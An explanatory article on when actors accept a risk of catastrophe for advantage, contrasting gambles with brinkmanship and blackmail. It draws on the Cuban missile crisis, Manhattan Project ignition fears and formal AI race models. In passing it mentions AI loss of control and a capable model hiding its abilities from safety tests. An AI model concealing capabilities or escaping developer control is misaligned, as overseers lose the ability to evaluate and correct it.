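# Accepting a risk of catastrophe for strategic advantage, and how it relates to coercion and blackmail

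## What is the difference between gambling on a catastrophe and threatening one?

Governments and companies sometimes accept a risk of disaster to gain something they want, such as a military lead, a market, or a concession from an opponent. During the Cold War, strategists studied this problem mainly for nuclear weapons. Economists have more recently studied it for artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for *pacing*, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. The opposite, *racing*, means developing as fast as possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that the leaders of several other American AI firms soon voiced support for pacing. Firms are reluctant to pace because they fear a competitor would use any slowdown to pull ahead.

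Suppose a company has built a new AI system, and its own staff estimate a 1 percent chance that the system will cause a catastrophe. The company releases it anyway, because the first firm to market will take most of the customers. The risk itself doesn't help the company, and if an engineer found a free way to eliminate it, the company would do so immediately.

In October 1962, President Kennedy sent the US fleet to "quarantine" Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle and withdraw its missiles there. The economist Thomas Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that the Soviet government then had about forty-eight hours to tell its steamers whether to seek a collision. A collision could have led to war, and that possibility gave the demand much of its force. If Kennedy had accepted a guarantee that no incident at sea could escalate, he would have lost leverage over the missiles.

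The company is making a *gamble on catastrophe*: a choice that brings an advantage and, as a side effect, a chance of disaster. Kennedy was practicing *brinkmanship*: coercion by deliberately raising a shared risk that neither side fully controls. In a gamble the risk is a by-product, and the actor would remove it if it could. In brinkmanship the risk is the instrument, and removing it removes the leverage. (Kennedy did not want a war, of course. He wanted the chance of one to stay in place until the Soviet Union gave way.)

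A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $p$ be the chance of catastrophe, $L$ what the actor loses if it happens, and $G$ what the actor gains if it doesn't. On average a gamble is worth

$$(1-p)G - pL,$$

which falls whenever $p$ rises, so the gambler's favorite $p$ is zero. For brinkmanship, let $V$ be the value of the concession and $c(p)$ the chance that the target yields, which depends on how much danger the target faces. If the danger runs only while the target holds out, the threat is worth roughly

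$$c(p)V - [1-c(p)]\,pL.$$

At $p = 0$, a target with no other reason to yield won't yield, so the threat is worthless. If brinkmanship is worth trying, the threatener's preferred $p$ is therefore above zero.

A threat also differs from a gamble in that it gains nothing unless the target knows about it. A gamble can succeed without anyone else knowing about the danger, and the gambler may well prefer that nobody does.

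### Coercion and its varieties

*Coercion* means changing what another actor does by threatening harm. Some writers also include the use of force, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) does. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes a threat to attack from an attack.

Coercion covers both *deterrence*, a threat meant to stop somebody from acting, and *compellence*, a threat meant to make somebody act or stop what they are already doing. Schelling, who proposed the term "compellence", said the two differ in timing and initiative. A state that wants to deter makes its threat and waits, as if it had laid a minefield, and the opponent decides when, if ever, to step on it. A state that wants to compel usually has to move first and set a deadline, and often has to keep up the pressure until the target complies. In the Cuban missile crisis, American warnings against installing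 the missiles were a failed attempt at deterrence. Once the missiles were in place, Kennedy had to compel their removal, which was harder.

Either kind of threat needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a reason to stop only if stopping means not getting shot. With deterrence, each quiet day tends to confirm the assurance. With compellence, the target has to wonder whether giving up one mile will bring a demand for the next, and Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble. A gamble includes no such assurance, since the company releasing its AI system isn't telling anyone that good behavior will make the danger go away.

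*Blackmail*, as used here, is coercion that demands a concession in return for not carrying out the harm. The word normally implies that the act is wrong, and writers disagree about whether it should. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) analyzes blackmail and deterrence as a single game, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener punishes or accepts. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose definition appears in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear blackmail*, reserves the term for nuclear threats that interfere with a country's moral liberty, by forcing it to do what it may rightly refuse to do or by deterring it from what it may rightly do. Kennedy's demand was blackmail under the neutral definition used here, but under McMahan's it depends on whether the Soviet Union was morally free to put missiles in Cuba, which Washington and Moscow would have disagreed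 about. The neutral definition is further from ordinary speech, but it lets people who disagree about whether a demand is just still agree on what kind of act it is.

Here, *existential coercion* means coercion by a threat that, if carried out, would destroy the target, or everyone including the threatener. These threats vary widely. A nuclear power that threatens a small unarmed state could carry out the threat and survive, but an actor that threatens to release something nobody can survive has to persuade the target that it is willing to destroy itself too. The term has no settled meaning in the literature. The nearest established phrase is "existential deterrence," which McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, coined for the idea that the mere existence of a force able to retaliate is enough to deter. In that phrase, "existential" refers to the existence of the weapons,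 not to how much they would destroy.

### What a gambler weighs

People usually judge a gamble by its *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the company in the first example stands to gain $10 billion from its release, and a catastrophe would wipe out the company, worth $100 billion. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the release has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or $8.9 billion, so it looks like an excellent bet to the company.

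Now suppose the same catastrophe would also do $5,000 billion of damage to everyone else. Counting that loss lowers the expected value by another $50 billion, to minus $41.1 billion, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Economists call a cost that falls on others an *externality*. A *hazard externality* is the part of a risk that falls on others and that the actor creating the risk doesn't count.

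In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses the term for competing AI labs, each of which gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys every lab's stake, so with three equal labs, each counts a third of the hazard it creates. The labs don't count harm to the public. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and affects the firms in no other way, though they note that firms that took social losses into account would find it easier to hold back. This is a reasonable way to model profit-seeking companies, but it means that the gap between what a lab counts and what everyone stands to lose is probably much larger than the gap between what it counts and what all the labs stand to lose.

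A gambler also weighs the *winner's prize*, meaning what the first to succeed gains over the others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country that wins the race safely a payoff of 1 and a country that loses safely a payoff of $1 - W$, where $W$ lies between 0 and 1. If $W$ is 0.2, the loser still gets 0.8 and has little reason to take chances. If $W$ is close to 1, the loser gets almost nothing, which is roughly what people mean by a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals. The model also includes a penalty for *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop. That penalty may exceed 1, so a catastrophe can hurt a country more than winning would help it.

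The prize matters because an actor compares a gamble with the result of holding back, which may also be bad. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), rational actors in a conflict may accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction over a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If taking the extinction risk removes all danger of defeat, the gamble is better in expectation only for someone who regards extinction as less than 9.9 times as bad as losing (0.99 divided by 0.10). For someone who regards it as a hundred times as bad, the expected loss from gambling is about ten times that of holding back. The example shows how a frightened government could talk itself into such a choice, but it isn't evidence that any government has reasoned this way.

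### Three games

When there is a rival, the best choice can depend on what the rival does. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, and three of its standard two-player games come up often in this subject. In each, both players choose between restraint and defection. A developer defects by racing, and a government in a crisis defects by refusing to back down.

The tables rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), following W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, and list A's rank before B's. Bold marks an *equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. Ranks like these show only the order of preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains, so a 4 is better than a 3 by an unspecified amount.

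**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Suppose A and B each choose whether to race, which here means defecting, or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game scenarios for testing AI models, includes an example in which two rival states can accept a verifiable limit on lethal autonomous weapons or accelerate. If both accept the limit, they keep rough military parity. If only one accelerates, it gains a decisive edge. If both accelerate, they get an expensive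 and dangerous arms race.

**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and defection if the other defects, so the obstacle to cooperation is mistrust. The name comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can desert to chase a rabbit. W. W. Norton gives the example of two states with troops massed on a shared border, where an accident could start a fight. If neither wants to attack, both would rather withdraw, but neither wants to withdraw alone.

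**Chicken**

| | B swerves | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| **A keeps going** | **4, 2** | 1, 1 |

In *chicken*, two drivers speed toward each other. The first to swerve is humiliated, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma except that the bottom two are swapped, so the best response to an opponent who won't yield is to swerve, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best response to defection is to defect. Each driver therefore has a reason to convince the other that he won't swerve, which is why writers on nuclear crises so often use this game.

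The three games loosely match the difference between gambling and threatening. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, players who race may be running a risk that none of them wants. In chicken, a player can use the danger to win a concession, because the other side fears the crash. But two companies could have chicken's preferences without either ever making a threat.

These games are also easy to misapply. All three assume that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses the term "Deadlock" for cases where at least one side does not, and repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider Deadlock first when observing a conflict. If a government would rather race than see everyone slow down, trust and bargaining won't reveal a shared interest in slowing down, because there isn't one.

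### Attacking instead of threatening

An actor worried about a rival's gamble can also launch a *preventive attack*, using force now to stop the rival from gaining an advantage later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build on this idea in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. MAIM is deterrence as long as the threat stops states from making such bids. If a state goes ahead and a rival sabotages its project, deterrence has failed and the sabotage is a preventive attack.

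A preventive attack resembles a gamble in that the attacker would prefer no danger of retaliation. Unlike blackmail, it does not require the target to agree to anything. The table compares all three.

| | Gamble on catastrophe | Blackmail | Preventive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who creates the risk** | The actor seeking an advantage | The threatener | The attacker, fearing a rival's future strength |
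| **What the risk is for** | Nothing; it is a side effect of gaining speed or position | Extracting a concession | Nothing; possible escalation is a side effect of stopping the rival |
| **Who bears it** | The actor, its rivals and bystanders | The target; in brinkmanship, the threatener and often bystanders too | The target first, then the attacker and others if the conflict spreads |
| **What the other side can do** | Race, hold back, negotiate limits, or try to stop the gambler | Comply, resist, or make a counterthreat | Beforehand, hide or protect the project, deter the attack, or give up the project; afterward, retaliate or absorb the loss |

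## When is it rational for a single actor to accept a small chance of catastrophe?

Take an actor with no rival, who can either gamble or leave things as they are. On average the gamble is worth $(1-p)G - pL$, as before, and leaving things alone is worth zero. The two are equal when

$$p^* = \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

An actor who maximizes expected value accepts any chance of catastrophe below the break-even risk $p^*$ and refuses any chance above it.

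Suppose a company would gain 1 from releasing a product and lose 99 in a catastrophe (only the ratio matters). Its break-even risk is 1/100, or 1 percent. If the catastrophe would cost everyone, the company included, a total of 9,999, the break-even risk for everyone together is 1/10,000, or 0.01 percent. Because of this hazard externality, any risk between 0.01 and 1 percent is profitable on average for the company but a net loss on average for everyone together.

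The calculation should also include other people's gains. If the product also gave the public benefits worth 100, the total gain would be 101 and the break-even risk for everyone would be back at 1 percent. Much of the disagreement about AI is over the size of that public benefit.

### Repeated gambles

A risk that seems tolerable once can become intolerable when an actor takes it repeatedly. If an actor runs an independent 1 percent risk every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5 percent. To limit the cumulative risk over 50 years to 1 percent, the actor would have to keep each year's risk to about 0.02 percent.

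The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies this to AI releases. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. (At 2 percent each, it takes 35.)

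The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger depends on one fixed but unknown fact, such as whether a certain reaction is possible, the first trial mostly settles the question and repeating it adds little risk. AI releases probably fall in between, since surviving ten models is some evidence that the eleventh is safe, but weaker evidence if the eleventh is much more capable.

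### Gambling for resurrection

Suppose the same company is weeks from bankruptcy and worth 1 instead of 99. It can lose only what it has left, so its break-even risk rises from 1 percent to 50 percent. The total loss for everyone together falls only from 9,999 to 9,901, so their break-even risk is still about 0.01 percent.

Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*. The usual example is a failing bank that makes very risky loans because a win would save it and others would cover most of a loss. A government about to lose a war can be in a similar position. The argument is weaker when the catastrophe would kill the decision-makers. A bankrupt company has nothing left to protect, but its executives still have their lives, and most presumably have families.

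### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The best-known case of scientists weighing a chance of ending the world comes from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. At a meeting of perhaps eight physicists at Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, described what followed in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Teller worried that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere.

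Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, took this seriously enough to cross the country by train to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled that they thought further experiments were necessary to rule the danger out (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether the nitrogen reaction could happen and found it "just incredibly unlikely." By Bethe's account, Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back. Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail.

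Fusion can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than electrons there radiate energy away, mostly as X-rays that escape through the cooler air around it. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Even in the harsher version, which assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

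The margin shrank as the temperature rose. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report's "disquieting feature": the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) put the air or water around an atomic bomb at roughly 1 million degrees. So the margin became that thin only at temperatures about a hundred thousand times higher than the bombs of the day could produce in air.

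In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton in *The American Weekly*. As retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the atomic bomb project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, so the number is uncertain. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

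Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible, so there had never been a probability to set a limit on. Many of Buck's quotations also match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, according to Nautilus. The interview is therefore weak evidence that anyone on the project ever adopted a numerical limit. But Bethe was less categorical soon after the war, when Time quoted him as telling a Senate committee that ignition was "extremely unlikely."

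**The German bomb.** Compton and Oppenheimer feared that German scientists were building a bomb of their own, and Nautilus gives this as their reason for pressing ahead while they tried to quantify the danger. For them, holding back was no longer worth zero. If holding back costs an actor $D$, the break-even risk becomes

$$p^* = \frac{G+D}{G+L}.$$

With $G = 1$ and $L = 9{,}999$, a $D$ of 99 raises the break-even risk from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. But according to Buck, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which amounts to saying that $L$ was so much larger than $D$ that preventing a German victory could justify almost no risk.

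The fear also turned out to be exaggerated. Germany never pursued a bomb with much conviction, because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war. It surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test in New Mexico, though the war with Japan went on.

**When the model may be wrong.** A calculation gives the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let $e$ be the chance that it contains a serious flaw, and $q$ the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is

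$$(1-e)p + eq.$$

Suppose the physicists calculated that $p$ was zero, but there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that they had missed something important, and a 1 in 100 chance that the air would burn if they had. The total risk would be 1 in 100,000, more than three times the limit Buck reported. These numbers are illustrative, but when the calculated risk is very small, nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Refining the calculation without checking its underlying assumptions does little to reduce that danger.

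Pessimistic assumptions protect against some errors, such as a wrong guess at how easily nitrogen fuses, but not against a process nobody thought of. Separate evidence is more useful there, and Bethe offered some in his 1946 article. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, whose centers reach about 20 million degrees. If those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. Bethe admitted that this check was imperfect, since physicists also relied on theory to estimate the temperatures inside stars.

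In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. They also think nobody could have declared ignition impossible in 1945 without such data. Bethe would have disagreed, because the theory had already held up in experiments with other light nuclei.

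Häggström compares the case with the release of AI models whose developers admit they need to do more research on the dangers. He quotes the end of the ignition report, which calls further work "highly desirable" because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations." The report came a year after the test, but he tells the story as though the test went ahead despite that warning. His comparison still has some merit, since nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction by July 1945. However, the physicists could calculate the danger from a well-tested theory, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

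### Imposing the risk on other people

Even if a gamble is worth taking on average, the person taking it may have no right to do so. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Almost anyone would refuse the offer. Häggström argues that AI companies are exposing eight billion people to danger without even asking them. He puts the current risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages, and he wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

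A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks deserves very serious weight. But he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, because the same method can make crossing the street seem monstrous, so he doesn't rest his case on expected deaths.

Häggström acknowledges that requiring consent is difficult. If every affected person had a veto, as a patient does in medicine, no large engineering project could go ahead, but people without a veto haven't given informed consent in the medical sense. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This standard is more workable, but the danger extends beyond any one country, and voters in an American election can't consent on behalf of people in India.

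In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects to treating delay as the safe choice. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom prefers to compare building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

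His simplest model applies the break-even formula to years of life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Success would then add 1,360 years and failure would lose 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the break-even risk is 20/60, or about 33 percent.

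The 97 percent figure is easy to misuse because it comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, and few people who want more caution want to rule out launching forever. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best policy is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it. He also counts only people who already exist, and says that his results don't by themselves imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless describes the paper as mostly favoring acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

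Bostrom responds well to people who assume that delay does no harm, but less well to the problem of consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk his own life in surgery, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. People's interests also differ. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable would do better to wait. His point about the worse off resembles gambling for resurrection, except that they would be risking their own lives as well as other people's.

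How much risk is worth taking also depends on how much people value becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models a society in which each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. He starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. As they get richer, they value life more relative to further growth, and stopping the use of AI becomes optimal when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10 percent growth divided by 1 percent risk).

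How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption adds less to well-being as people get richer. If γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should use the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

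Jones also works out the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting under different assumptions about what AI would bring:

| γ | 10 percent yearly growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk. Longer life raises the acceptable risk a great deal, because extinction would take away the same kind of good. So Jones and Bostrom agree that the strongest case for accepting a large risk rests on medical benefits.

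In this model, caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, unlimited consumption and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls to about 3 percent if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but rises to about 91 percent if AI halves them, because future generations would live longer too.

Unlike the company, Jones counts everyone's losses, so a high threshold here doesn't come from ignoring other people. But he treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and he notes that their view could justify lower thresholds. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

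### Probabilities that nobody knows

Jones says he made up the 1 percent annual risk. If the figure is 2 percent, society should not use the AI at all, even with γ = 1. A difference of one percentage point, which nobody knows how to measure, therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

Someone estimating the risk from a new AI system doesn't know the odds the way a bookmaker knows the odds on a fair die. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argued that many reasonable people treat known and unknown odds differently. In the standard illustration, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single estimate of the mix in the second urn can explain this, since red and black can't both have a chance below one half. Ellsberg's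 explanation is that people who don't know the odds often act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate.

This can reverse the decision for the company with a break-even risk of 1 percent. Suppose its best estimate of the danger is 0.5 percent, but its experts can't rule out 5 percent. If it gives the best estimate three quarters of the weight and the worst case one quarter, it will act as if the risk were about 1.6 percent and refuse the gamble.

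Ellsberg's account doesn't specify how much weight the worst case should get, and he was describing how people choose more than proving that they ought to choose that way. Ambiguity can also affect both sides of a choice. In 1942 Compton knew neither the odds of igniting the atmosphere nor the odds of a German bomb, so a person who gave extra weight to the worst case in both would not automatically favor stopping.

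Ambiguity about the odds is a stronger reason for caution when waiting would reveal more about them. In Bostrom's model of periodic safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. Häggström doubts that current tests can be trusted that much, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might hide its abilities. Even the tests in Bostrom's model usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, so they would be little help to an actor whose break-even risk is 1 percent.

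## Why does having a rival make actors accept more risk?

A company with no rival can keep testing an AI system until it is satisfied, and it loses only time by waiting. If a rival is close behind, the company may also lose the market. In the break-even formula, losing the market adds to $D$, the loss from holding back, and a larger $D$ raises the risk worth accepting. A rival also makes waiting less useful, because the rival may cause the catastrophe anyway.

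The rival is making the same calculation, so neither company can assume the other's behavior is fixed. Each company's best level of caution depends on how cautious the other is.

### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Much of the later work on AI races starts from this model.

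Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level $s$, its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1 - s$.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is $1 - e$, where $e$ is *enmity*. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers losing as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means another firm's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

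Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, A leads by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win by setting its own just below 0.5. Winning would give B about 0.5, while losing would give it 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so B cuts its precautions. To stay ahead, A lowers its safety level to 0.6. B would now have to go below 0.3 to win, and since losing also gives it 0.3, it has no reason to try, so A wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

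Without a competitor, A would have chosen total safety. B never builds anything, so the whole 40 percent comes from A's need to stay out of B's reach. In general, if the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, its safety level is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or 1 if that comes to more than 1. With $e = 1$, A's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. With $e$ at 0.3 or below, A can afford total safety. Because $e$ compares losing with disaster, a worse disaster lowers it, though whether that would make real rivals stop is a harder question.

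### More teams, more enmity, more information

The equilibrium changes if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$, and $n$ teams all choose the same safety level.

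If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon es/\mu$. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$, so it costs $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

again with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less safety. So does a low $\mu$, because when teams differ little in capability, a small saving on precautions buys a large improvement in the odds.

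Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which all capabilities are public. With $\mu = 2$, so that capabilities vary by up to twice the cost of total safety, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, $e$ = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
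| **2 teams, $e$ = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, $e$ = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, $e$ = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team without this information has to act as if it were average, but one that knows it is weak will take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival just behind it will drop most of its precautions.

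In some cases, though, public information is safer than private information. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, it lowers the risk from 56 percent to 42 percent. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

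The effect of more teams and more enmity seems much more robust than the effect of information, which depends on the model's extreme assumption that the tiniest advantage in score guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes this assumption, so that a small lead only improves a state's odds. Information then has two opposing effects, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. The corner-cutting tends to outweigh the reduced competition only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win.

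Rivals also need to know whether the other side has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently. If news of a stop travels too slowly, neither firm can count on the other to respond in time, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. So the 2013 result is a poor argument for secrecy between AI labs. Hiding how far ahead a lab is might make a race safer in some circumstances, but hiding whether it has slowed down probably makes the race more dangerous.

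Other models change who takes the risk or who bears it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the danger falls only on the developers who skip safety procedures, which gives them more reason to be careful than a danger shared with everybody would. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a state that is behind in a technology race. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

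### How much faster do rivals go?

The safety levels in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no units, so the model can't express a race's effect in months. Gan tries to do this for three AI labs during a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and researching safety. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the lab chooses a fixed share for capability research.

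Gan divides the danger in two. *State hazard* comes from running models at their current level of capability, so it builds up month after month even if progress stops. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable model before anybody knows how it will behave, so it builds up with each advance. *Safety knowledge*, the stock of what safety research has learned so far, reduces both. If $F$ is capability, $\dot{F}$ the speed at which it is rising and $S$ the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard at any moment is

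$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S},$$

where $h(F)$ sets the state hazard and $k(F)$ the step hazard per unit of progress. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level, exposed to the state hazard. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only add exposure, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

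Gan calls the hazard avoided by one more month of delay the "value of a month." At racing speed it is about 8.3 percent, enough to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to roughly 73 percent. Waiting a month costs the industry as a whole very little by comparison, because at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, receiving profits a month later reduces their present value by 0.25 percent.

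A single lab sees the trade differently, for two reasons. First, with three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which is the hazard externality. Second, the labs compete for a winner's prize, which Gan sets at half the industry's final value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5, so if only one lab waits a month, it loses about 2.5 percent of its expected payoff to the others.

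Together with the later profits, the month costs the lab 2.75 percent. It counts only a third of the benefit, so it will wait only if the month is worth at least three times that, or 8.25 percent. With $N$ labs, discount rate $r$, prize share $\pi$ and contest sensitivity $\kappa$ (how strongly the prize depends on arriving early), the general condition is

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $V$ is the value of a month. A common rule that moves all the labs together takes nobody's prize away and counts the whole hazard, so its condition is just $V \geq r$.

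Gan also calculates what would happen with only one of the two forces:

| | Each lab counts a third of its hazard | Each lab counts all of its hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed helps win the prize** | Waits if a month is worth 8.25%; puts 50% of compute into capability research; 75% chance of catastrophe | Waits if a month is worth 2.75%; 3.1% of compute; 33% chance |
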